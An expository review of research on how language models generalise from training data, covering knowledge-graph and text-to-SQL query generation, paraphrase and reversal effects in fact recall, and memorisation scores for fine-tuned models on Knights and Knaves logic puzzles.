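A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a "producer" link between a play and the person who produced it. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, released GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions about a large public knowledge graph called Freebase. The queries are built from schema items, which are types of link, classes of thing such as "theatre", and functions such as counting. If $S_q$ is the set of schema items that question $q$ needs and $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set that occurs in training, the three levels are:

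- **I.i.d.** (independent and identically distributed): $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.
- **Compositional**: $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, but no training question has the same query template.
- **Zero-shot**: at least one item in $S_q$ does not occur in training.

For example, a model may have trained on separate questions about producers, where plays were staged and the capacity of theatres. A compositional question would combine these by asking which theatres with at least 10,000 seats have staged something by a given producer. If training contained nothing about television, a question about who created a programme would be zero-shot. Half of the test questions are zero-shot and come from subject areas absent from training, and the rest are split equally between the other two levels.

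Gu and colleagues tested two systems. One writes a query, and the other lists the possible queries within two links of the things named in the question, then ranks those queries. They ran each system with BERT, an early pretrained language model, and with GloVe, an older set of word vectors that represent a word the same way in every context. The table gives the percentage of queries that were exactly right.

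| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the query, BERT | 51.8 | 31.0 | 25.7 |
| Writes the query, GloVe | 50.5 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Ranks candidates, BERT | 59.9 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Ranks candidates, GloVe | 62.2 | 40.0 | 28.9 |

BERT made almost no difference to the query-writing system's score on familiar templates, but it nearly doubled the score on new combinations and raised it from 3.0% to 25.7% on unseen items. Testing only familiar templates would have missed this benefit. The ranking system did better than the query-writing system on both kinds of new question, partly because it never has to assemble a query itself.

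Some of the drop on new combinations probably occurs because those questions are harder, even for models that weren't fine-tuned. *GAPD* (2026) lists GrailQA results for three systems that prompt a general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning one. These systems scored 6 to 10 points lower on compositional questions than on i.i.d. ones, compared with 21 points lower for the BERT system that writes queries.

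RnG-KBQA, one of the best systems by 2023, got 83.5% of GrailQA's zero-shot queries exactly right, about the same as its overall score. In *Exploring the Reasons for Non-generalizability of KBQA systems*, Khosla, Dutt and colleagues (2023) took RnG-KBQA and three other systems trained on GrailQA and tested them on three other datasets that also use Freebase. They told the systems which people, places and things each question referred to, so mistakes in identifying them couldn't affect the scores. On questions with schema items absent from GrailQA's training data, RnG-KBQA scored only 44.4% on GraphQ, 22.6% on WebQSP and 18.4% on ComplexWebQuestions.

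Most of GrailQA's zero-shot questions are structurally easy. Khosla and colleagues classified 3,604 of them and found that 3,503 had one of the three simplest shapes. But structure can't fully explain why RnG-KBQA does better on GrailQA than on WebQSP, because even on zero-shot questions that need only a single link, it scored 87.1% on GrailQA and 31.4% on WebQSP.

Wording probably accounts for part of the rest. GrailQA's questions began as descriptions of a query diagram, and some still read like one, such as "what ship designer designed a ship that is designed by pete melvin?" WebQSP's questions came from Google's search suggestions. They average 6.6 words, against 11.0 in GrailQA, and have about half as many common nouns, which gives a model fewer hints about which schema items to use. The evidence is correlational, since Khosla and colleagues compared whole datasets and did not reword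 individual questions. Still, it shows that a model can handle new schema items in one style of question and fail when the style changes too.

### emrQA and training on paraphrases

emrQA isolates the effect of wording better. Its questions about patients' medical records come from templates such as "Does this patient have a history of |problem|?", with a condition such as leukaemia in the slot. Templates with the same meaning form a group, and every question in a group needs the same kind of query.

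In *Advancing Seq2seq with Joint Paraphrase Learning*, Min, Raghavan and Szolovits (2020) found that their baseline network wrote 85.2% of the queries correctly when they split the data at random. It scored 54.7% when they held out whole question templates but kept others with the same meaning in training. Accuracy fell by about 31 points even though the second test required no new type of query. The training data already contained many paraphrases, so ordinary augmentation had not prevented the drop.

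The team then trained the network to do two more things with each question $x$ and a paraphrase $p$ of it. It had to generate $p$ from $x$, and it had to represent the two questions by similar internal vectors, $e_x$ and $e_p$. The combined loss was

$$L = L_t + \alpha(L_g + \beta L_d), \qquad L_d = 1 - \cos(e_x, e_p),$$

where $L_t$ is the loss for the query, $L_g$ is the loss for generating the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $L_d$ is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Accuracy on held-out templates rose to 63.8%, and the gap shrank to about 23 points.

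Min and colleagues got a better result from a simpler change, giving the baseline word vectors pretrained on a large body of clinical text. It scored 67.6% without any paraphrase objective, and adding both objectives lowered the score slightly, to 66.7%. This makes sense because performance depended largely on 338 test questions containing words that never occurred in training, such as "considered" in "has the patient ever been considered for" a condition. Training on other paraphrases can't teach a network words that don't appear in them. Pretraining didn't reliably help either. When the team replaced the whole part of the baseline that processes the question with a clinical version of BERT, accuracy was only 52.5%.

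### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Even before fine-tuning, today's models are much better at English and SQL than the networks of 2018 and 2020 were, and once fine-tuned they handle plain rewording far better. New query structures still cause large drops in accuracy.

Small models can behave much like the slot-filling baseline. *Conversational Lexicography* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Phi-1.5 to query a knowledge graph of dictionary data. On new query structures, GPT-2's score on one measure of correctness fell from 0.84 to 0.41, and Phi-1.5's from 0.84 to 0.70. Phi-1.5 put the details of the question in the right places but stuck closely to query structures from its training data.

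Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, held out whole templates from a corrected version of Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. A fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B answered 69.7% of the test questions correctly. There is no matching score for familiar templates, so the gap between familiar and new templates is unknown. The score is higher than the copying network's on every 2018 query split except Academic's, although the datasets differ. When trained on the shorter queries and tested on the longer ones, Llama scored 36.1%. A system that prompted GPT-4 with examples scored 86.0% on held-out templates and 66.4% on longer queries. Longer queries are evidently harder in general, but the fine-tuned model's score fell further.

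They also tried to catch the mistakes by rejecting queries the model produced with low confidence. On held-out templates, the filter they examined most closely caught 91% of Llama's errors, but it also rejected so many correct queries that the share of questions answered correctly fell from 69.7% to 17.3%.

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) is the nearest modern equivalent of the 2018 experiment. It fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 50,000 questions from 24 query templates, with varied synonyms and phrasing. The questions concern a database of the objects that influenced an image classifier's decisions, for example "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" The model answered 95.2% of new instances correctly, and 89.6% when the database covered a different image collection with other object names. It scored 45.1% on 182 questions with unfamiliar phrasing and 19.5% on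 118 questions that needed SQL constructs absent from training.

The second drop was nearly all or nothing. Gemma answered every question that required a longer chain of familiar filters, but none that required a ranking function or an if-then expression. In those cases it produced the closest template it had learned. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation because the query still runs. For a user it could be worse than an error message, since the database returns a plausible answer to a different question. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 did no better, scoring 34.3% on the two sets combined, against 35.0% for the 9B model.

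The 45.1% probably understates how well the model handles plain rewording, because some of those questions required comparisons or several steps, and others used slang or double negatives. When the only change was a synonym, accuracy was 89.3%. General-purpose models also lose accuracy on reworded questions. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, paraphrased Spider questions and found that accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 62.9% to 42.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

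Li, Pourreza and colleagues at Google (2026) have since measured how performance changes as questions differ more from the training data. In *Know Your Context Bank*, they break each query into decisions, such as which column to filter or what to count, and calculate how many decisions two queries share. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-12B on 1,501 questions about 14 databases until the models could reproduce the training queries. They also trained a control version of Qwen on the same number of questions about other databases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by how much of the query's logic was new.

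| Model | Reworded only | About a quarter new | About half new | About three quarters new | Databases not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 48.4 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 37.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, control | 54.4 | 39.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 92.4 | 55.0 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemma, before fine-tuning | 71.8 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 98.0 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |

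Both models did well on reworded questions, but this partly tested memory, because a reworded question has exactly the same query as the original, including the names and numbers. For questions with new logic, comparing Qwen with the control is fairer than looking at the raw drop in its score, because Qwen did better on the reworded group even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Qwen beat the control by 38 points on reworded questions, 15.5 when a quarter of the logic was new, 9 when half was new and 1 when three quarters was new. The last group has only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points there means little.

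This decline also occurs without fine-tuning, because an example is less useful for a question that has less in common with it. Li and colleagues also gave Gemini-3.8-Flash three similar training examples in its prompt. The examples raised its accuracy by 22 points on reworded questions, 12 points on questions where a quarter of the logic was new, and 3 points where three quarters was new.

Gemma, however, scored 15 points lower after fine-tuning than before when half of the logic was new, and 12 points lower on databases outside its training data. Its accuracy on those databases fell as its recall of the training questions improved. Gemma was trained at a higher learning rate than Qwen, which showed no such loss, so a lower rate might have prevented the loss.

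## Facts taught in one wording and asked for in another

A text-to-SQL model can find out which courses Professor Smith teaches by querying a database. A model that answers from memory must have learned the fact in training, often from a statement rather than a question and answer. Researchers have tested how well models answer questions about facts learned from statements, using small models trained from scratch, large pretrained models fine-tuned on invented facts, and released models with no further training.

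### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models, most with 124 million or 302 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A program chose each sentence from about 50 templates, which used different wordings for the same fact, such as "was born on" and "came into this world on".

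After this pretraining, the models could complete the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them with identically worded questions about the other half. The models had trained on the second group's biographies but not on questions about those people.

When each person had one biography, a model with all its parameters fine-tuned answered nearly every question about the first group correctly and almost none about the second. A 682-million-parameter model, pretrained on each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way. Training a small number of added parameters instead worked slightly better. The table shows the 124-million-parameter model's accuracy on the second group with this method.

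| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five in the same wording, in random orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings and random orders | 96.6% |

The amount of pretraining was the same in every row, so a model with five biographies per person trained on each one about a fifth as often. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra repetition. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, and rewording alone left more than half of the answers wrong.

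### Where a model stores a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why order matters so much. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's hidden states. They ran the biographies through the pretrained model and applied a probe just before each fact. If the probe can predict Anya's employer right after her name, the model has linked the employer to the name.

With one biography per person in a fixed order, the probe correctly predicted the start of the employer's name only about 2% of the time at the earlier positions, which is close to guessing. Just before the employer appeared, its accuracy jumped to 99.5%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the combination of everything before it, which included the person's name, birth date, where they grew up, where they studied, and what they studied. A question that gives only the name leaves out the rest.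 With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right 99.9% of the time even before the first fact.

Birth dates came straight after the name in the fixed order, so the model should have linked them to the name even without any variety. Its accuracy on birth dates was 33%, far above its average of 9.7% for all six facts.

In a second test, the probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions across the different kinds of training data. A probe shows what a classifier can extract from a hidden state, which may differ from what the model uses to answer. But the two tests and the birth dates all support the explanation that the model had the fact but the question did not lead to it. This would also explain why fine-tuning came too late.

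### Varied text about other people

Rewording only some of the facts can be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the original people, who still had one biography each, in random order. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by a language model for both groups, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

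The extra text had to resemble the biographies. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not solve the problem, and the benefit was smaller when the celebrities' biographies had shuffled sentences and other people's did not. The celebrity data probably taught the model to link facts to names, even for people with only one biography.

Another remedy was to include questions in pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on a mix of everyone's biographies and questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. However, questions made up 80% of that training text, which would be unusual for a general-purpose model.

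Developers have since used augmentation on real factual text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, cites the biography experiments as its motivation. The team first rewrote a limited set of sources, mainly Russian-language encyclopedias and a factual knowledge base. Longer pretraining runs did not bring the expected gains, so the team extended the rewriting to a broader collection of web documents. They credit augmentation and better document selection with the largest contributions to the final model's gains on factual questions, but this doesn't show how much augmentation contributed by itself.

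Five versions may also be too few outside a simplified experiment. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the five-version result but uses 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, to imitate how facts appear in natural text.

Rewriting at that scale is expensive. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method for manuals and other niche documents that rarely repeat a fact. They replace random pieces of the training input with other text but still train the model to predict the original continuation. This could make the model less dependent on the exact words before a fact, though it leaves the facts in the same order.

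### The Reversal Curse

All of the biographies gave the person's name before the facts, and so did all of the questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested questions that reversed this order. For example, they tested whether a model that had learned that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* could say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. This is more than a rewording, because the answer is now the name instead of the description.

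"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty of the facts were always worded with the name first, and another thirty with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The models were then tested on new phrasings in both orders. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters).

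| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is partly a result of the scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. Scoring doesn't explain the zeros, because for facts taught with the name first, the GPT-3 models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

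Training on more paraphrases did not help the model recall facts in reverse. When Berglund and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3 model on 100 name-first and 100 description-first facts, each in 100 paraphrases, it scored 99.9% on the description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Adding a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help either. Allen-Zhu and Li got a different result with celebrities, but their experiment involved 100,000 extra people and took place during pretraining, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

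The training loss suggests a reason. Suppose a sentence gives a name $n$ followed by a description $d$. Ignoring the words in between, the model's log-probability for the sentence is

$$\log p(n) + \log p(d \mid n),$$

and training raises both terms. A reversed question requires a high $p(n \mid d)$, the probability of the name when the description comes first, and the loss contains no such term. A paraphrase in the same order only adds more terms of the same kind. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, noting that each update depends on predicting the second item from the first and not on having to do the opposite later.

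A small change in wording can reverse the order without anyone noticing. In another of their experiments, Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" gave the right answer to more than 80% of held-out questions. With "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", they scored below 7%. Most people would call these two instructions paraphrases. (Paraphrasing the instructions for a task, as opposed to a fact, raises separate issues.)

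Later work supports the idea that a model needs to practise predicting the item a question asks for. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide parts of the text and make the model fill them in. Reversal worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the item that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions separately, rather than as a single fact it could use either way.

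*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. If Ana is a teacher, "Which person is a teacher?" has many correct answers, so a model that names someone else may still be right. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions intended to fit only one person.

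Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading deployed model, on real celebrities without fine-tuning it. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 had already got all of those pairs right in the other direction, so the drop is steeper than the two percentages suggest. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in the training data, and the researchers treat the result as tentative.

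### Facts in the prompt

The same models can reverse a fact when it is given in the prompt. In Berglund and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 models of every size did this correctly at least 96% of the time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash an entire dataset, either as fine-tuning data or as text in the prompt.

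A test on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct name and three wrong ones. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it was almost never right, although random guessing would have scored 25%. Fine-tuning had taught it which names tend to be answers, so it always gave higher probabilities to names that had come at the end of training examples, whatever the description.

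Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They asked a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. They also showed it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus the generated text raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions to about the level reached when the data was in the prompt.

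This remedy is useful, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model had learned to reverse facts. The instructions for the rephrasings included examples of reversals, so the new training data probably already stated many of the facts in the tested direction. Ordinary paraphrases had failed because they didn't include these reversals.

Three other datasets replaced familiar words with invented ones, so the model couldn't rely on anything from pretraining. One contained comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which the model had to reverse. Another contained syllogisms: if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The third described 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, in 2,200 short documents. On all three, putting the data in the prompt generally worked better than plain fine-tuning, and adding inferences to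 the fine-tuning data often worked better still.

One exception was the third dataset, where plain fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents gave away the answer. For instance, a document stating that eagles have wings makes it easier to associate eagles with birds. Questions about a category that appeared in only one training fact remained hard with every method tested. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the data in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, but it still benefited from the added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, so the size of these effects may differ in other models.

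Adding inferences also improved answers to rephrased questions that kept the original direction. Augmentation can therefore help with changes in wording and direction if the added text covers both.

### What released models can recall

Real facts usually appear in many texts, which may give them in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 released models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve. They did no fine-tuning, and used ten questions per fact and eight answers to each question.

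To test storage, the researchers gave the model the text of an article up to a missing name, date or other item, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the item. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers on either task were right. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four short questions. Two followed the order of the article, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled if the model got all four right more than half of the time. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models, as percentages of all the facts.

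| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| Stored and recalled directly | 72.2 | 61.6 |
| Stored but recalled only after reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 |
| Stored but not recalled | 10.9 | 12.2 |

Without reasoning first, the models failed to recall between 26% and 34% of the facts despite having stored them. These figures overstate how many facts were out of reach, because a fact counted as stored after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. In the larger models, only 15% to 30% of the recall failures occurred in both directions, so the model could still answer the question one way round for most of these facts. The article text may also have helped the models guess, although the team tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

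Released models still make errors when a factual question is reversed, but plain rewording seems to matter little. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the order was reversed. This gap is far smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, probably because much of the training data already contained the reverse order. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural versions.

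Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model had four answers to choose from. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. But a model could also solve these questions using only the forward direction. For example, given the names of four bands, it can check which one it associates with the Boardwalk. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, possibly because it let the model propose candidates and test them in a similar way.

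Obscure facts were harder to recall as well. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages. This is to be expected from the biography experiments if obscure facts appear in fewer wordings and orders, but page views are only a rough guide to how a fact appeared in the training data.

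## Knights and Knaves puzzles after fine-tuning

A logic puzzle states everything needed to solve it, unlike a question such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, which a model can answer only if it has learned the fact. But a model trained on the puzzle may still answer from memory. Researchers have tried to detect this by changing the puzzle slightly and checking whether the model still gets it right.

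Knights and Knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each inhabitant makes a statement, and the solver must work out who is which. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning that they are the same type.

If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two are of different types and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, so Jacob is a knave.

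For $N$ people, let $B_i$ be true if person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be that person's statement. A solution is any assignment of types that makes

$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1) \land (B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2) \land \dots \land (B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

true. A program can find it by trying all $2^N$ assignments. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used such a program to generate puzzles with two to eight people, keeping only those with exactly one solution. An answer had to identify everyone correctly, so a random guess would succeed 25% of the time with two people and 0.4% of the time with eight.

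### Training and the six changes

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on each size of puzzle separately. They used 1,000 training puzzles per size, except for two-person puzzles, where they used 200 because so few distinct ones exist. They trained some versions of the models on the answers only and others on the answers plus reasoning steps written by a program, which tried each person in turn as a knight or a knave and backtracked when it reached a contradiction. Llama went through its training puzzles about 50 times and GPT-4o-mini five times.

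The puzzles were hard for most models of the time. Apart from OpenAI's o1, general-purpose models solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones.

The team then changed the puzzles in six ways. The table applies each change to the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause of a statement | Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |
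| A whole statement | Oliver says that if he is a knight, then so is Jacob | Both are knights |
| Uncommon names | Oliver becomes Zephyr | Same types |
| Different role names | Knights become saints and knaves become sinners | Same types |
| Order of statements | Jacob's statement comes first | Same types |
| Flipped roles | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie, with the two words swapped throughout | Oliver is a knave, Jacob is a knight |

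Xie and colleagues describe the first two as changes to the puzzle's mathematics and the other four as changes to its language. Of those four, new names, new role names and a new order reword the puzzle, but flipping the roles changes a rule.

Changing a clause or a statement always changes the solution but keeps the method and roughly the same difficulty, so the result is close to a new puzzle of the same size, much like Ana's apple question with new numbers. The structural change in this study is the number of people, since a puzzle with more people needs more steps.

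### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues reasoned that a student who has memorised the practice questions will do well on those questions and badly on slightly different ones. Their Local Inconsistency-based Memorization Score (LiMem) combines the two signs:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency ratio})$$

The LiMem score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but fails in the changed one. It equals the model's accuracy on the original puzzles times one minus the consistency ratio, which is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 95 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 95 after the change, its consistency ratio is 50/95, or about 0.53, and its LiMem score is $0.95 \times (1 - 50/95) = 0.45$.

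A model has a LiMem of 0 if it solves every version of the puzzles or if it solves none, so accuracy has to be reported alongside LiMem.

### Memorisation and generalisation grow together

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles with a moderate number of people, such as three or five, whether or not it had trained on reasoning steps. On eight-person training puzzles, LiMem, a memorization score, reached about 0.5. Llama generally had higher scores than GPT-4o-mini.

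Both models were less consistent when the problem changed than when only the wording did. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models could use their general understanding of language to handle other phrasings. This may be right, but rewording a puzzle doesn't change its solution, so a model could also answer correctly by matching the puzzle to a stored answer.

With flipped roles, accuracy was close to zero, and Llama's LiMem was about 0.8. A random guess would solve 12.5% of three-person puzzles, so the models were making a systematic mistake. They had probably gone on treating knights as truthful, as they were in every training puzzle. Xie and colleagues also suspect an association between knights and honesty that the models already had. Neither explanation involves remembering particular puzzles. A model that could solve any ordinary puzzle but ignored the new definition would have a LiMem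 close to 1, so the score is a poor measure of memorisation for this change. (In a card game and the puzzle game Sokoban, Lin and colleagues got the best results by combining chain-of-thought supervision with varied rules in training.)

The same models also became better at puzzles they had not trained on. Training on puzzles of one size usually raised accuracy on both smaller and larger ones. In the most impressive case, GPT-4o-mini trained on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with no reasoning steps. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from near zero, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. There are roughly $10^{24}$ possible eight-person puzzles of this kind, so memorised answers could not have covered the test.

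Reasoning steps generally helped GPT-4o-mini even more. The one exception came after training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with reasoning steps, when the model did surprisingly poorly on two-person puzzles, sometimes repeating the same assumptions until it reached its length limit.

As training continued, LiMem rose on the training puzzles, even though the models failed a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved once those puzzles were changed. Both can happen because LiMem multiplies this share, the inconsistency, by accuracy. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 30 of those 40 after a change. Its inconsistency is 75% and its LiMem is 0.30. If it later solves 95 and fails 45 of those after a change, its inconsistency drops to 47%, but its LiMem rises to 0.45. The finding that memorisation and generalisation grow together is therefore partly a product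 of the score, which cannot be high while accuracy is low. The falling inconsistency and the gains on new puzzles are better evidence of generalisation.

More training does not always make a model more consistent. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added harmless opening phrases to school mathematics problems and compared normally trained models with ones trained for too long. The overtrained models scored 1.7 points lower on average with these phrases. This is a small effect on a different task, but it is a reason not to assume that longer training will keep helping on Knights and Knaves puzzles.

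### Hidden states and wrong answers

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning inside the versions of Llama trained on answers alone. They gave the models 200 correct and 200 incorrect claims, each consisting of a puzzle followed by a conclusion such as "Jacob is a knight", and fitted a probe to tell them apart. The probe was almost perfect around the 14th or 15th layer, while its accuracy for the original Llama was usually below 90%. It also became accurate at later layers for puzzles with more people, as one would expect if the model was working towards a solution.

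However, the team scored the probe on the same 400 claims they had used to fit it. Hidden states in a model of this size have thousands of dimensions, and a probe with that many inputs can fit almost any set of 400 labels. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself. The improvement over the original model is more informative, because the team used the same procedure for both.

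In another experiment, Xie and colleagues made every training answer wrong by switching at least one person between knight and knave. Llama still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the identities that remained correct. But they chose the number of switches at random, from one up to the number of people, so five-person answers had on average three identities wrong and two right. Some of Llama's improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. Before fine-tuning, it solved almost no three-person puzzles. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

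GPT-4o-mini, which started out much better, did not improve when all the training answers were wrong, and it got worse at smaller puzzles. It did improve when no more than half the answers were wrong. It also learned from flawed reasoning steps followed by correct answers. One wrong step slowed its progress, and shuffling the steps did more damage.

A later experiment shows how a model can learn a general method and memorise exceptions to it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model first learned to add, and for a while it gave the correct sums even for the examples with wrong answers. It memorised the wrong answers later. After it had done so, the first digit of the correct sum could still be read from the third of its four layers about half the time, and the memorised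 digit replaced it in the last layer.

Du and colleagues found that memorisation even depended on the general method. They trained another model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. Removing the mentor's identity from the hidden states made the model worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised, although it could in principle have stored them without using the mentor. These models were tiny and most of their training data was correct, so the experiment doesn't explain how Llama improved when trained only on wrong answers. It does show that a model that has memorised an answer may still be able to work it out.

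### Does inconsistency show memorisation?

A model that solves a puzzle but fails a changed version may have memorised the original. But the original may also be difficult enough that the model solves it only some of the time, or the changed version may be harder despite the team's efforts to keep the difficulty the same.

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) give evidence that models are less consistent on harder problems. They put competition mathematics problems to several released models in seven versions with the same meaning, including a reordered one, one written as a dialogue and a Chinese translation. They then compared how inconsistent each model was on a problem with the share of other models that got it wrong. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on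 another. Among problems that the model had answered correctly in their original form, it was still 0.55 and 0.42.

In one case, Qwen3-8B solved a problem that 75% of the models in the comparison group had failed, but then solved only two of the seven reworded versions. LiMem would count most of these failures as evidence of memorisation, but the model may have failed because the problem was near the limit of its ability.

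Bao and colleagues' result does not rule out memorisation, because a model is more likely to solve a very hard problem if it has trained on the answer. Li et al. (2025) found in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* that models relied more on memorised patterns in complex or rare cases. Difficulty and memorisation may therefore often occur together, and inconsistency alone is not enough to tell them apart.

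Xie and colleagues' test puzzles provide a better comparison because the models had not trained on them. Any inconsistency on these puzzles must have a cause other than training on them, such as difficulty. With five or eight people per puzzle, the models were more consistent on the test puzzles they solved than on the training puzzles they solved. With three people, there was little difference. If the changes had only made the puzzles harder, consistency should have fallen about equally in both groups. The solved training puzzles probably included more hard ones, but that is because the models had trained on their answers.

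Memorisation is therefore a good explanation for some of the inconsistency on larger puzzles, but LiMem overestimates how much. In the worked example, the model solved 95 training puzzles but failed 45 of them after a change. If it also failed 30% of the test puzzles it had solved after the same kind of change, about 29 of the 45 failures would be expected without memorisation, leaving about 16 to explain.

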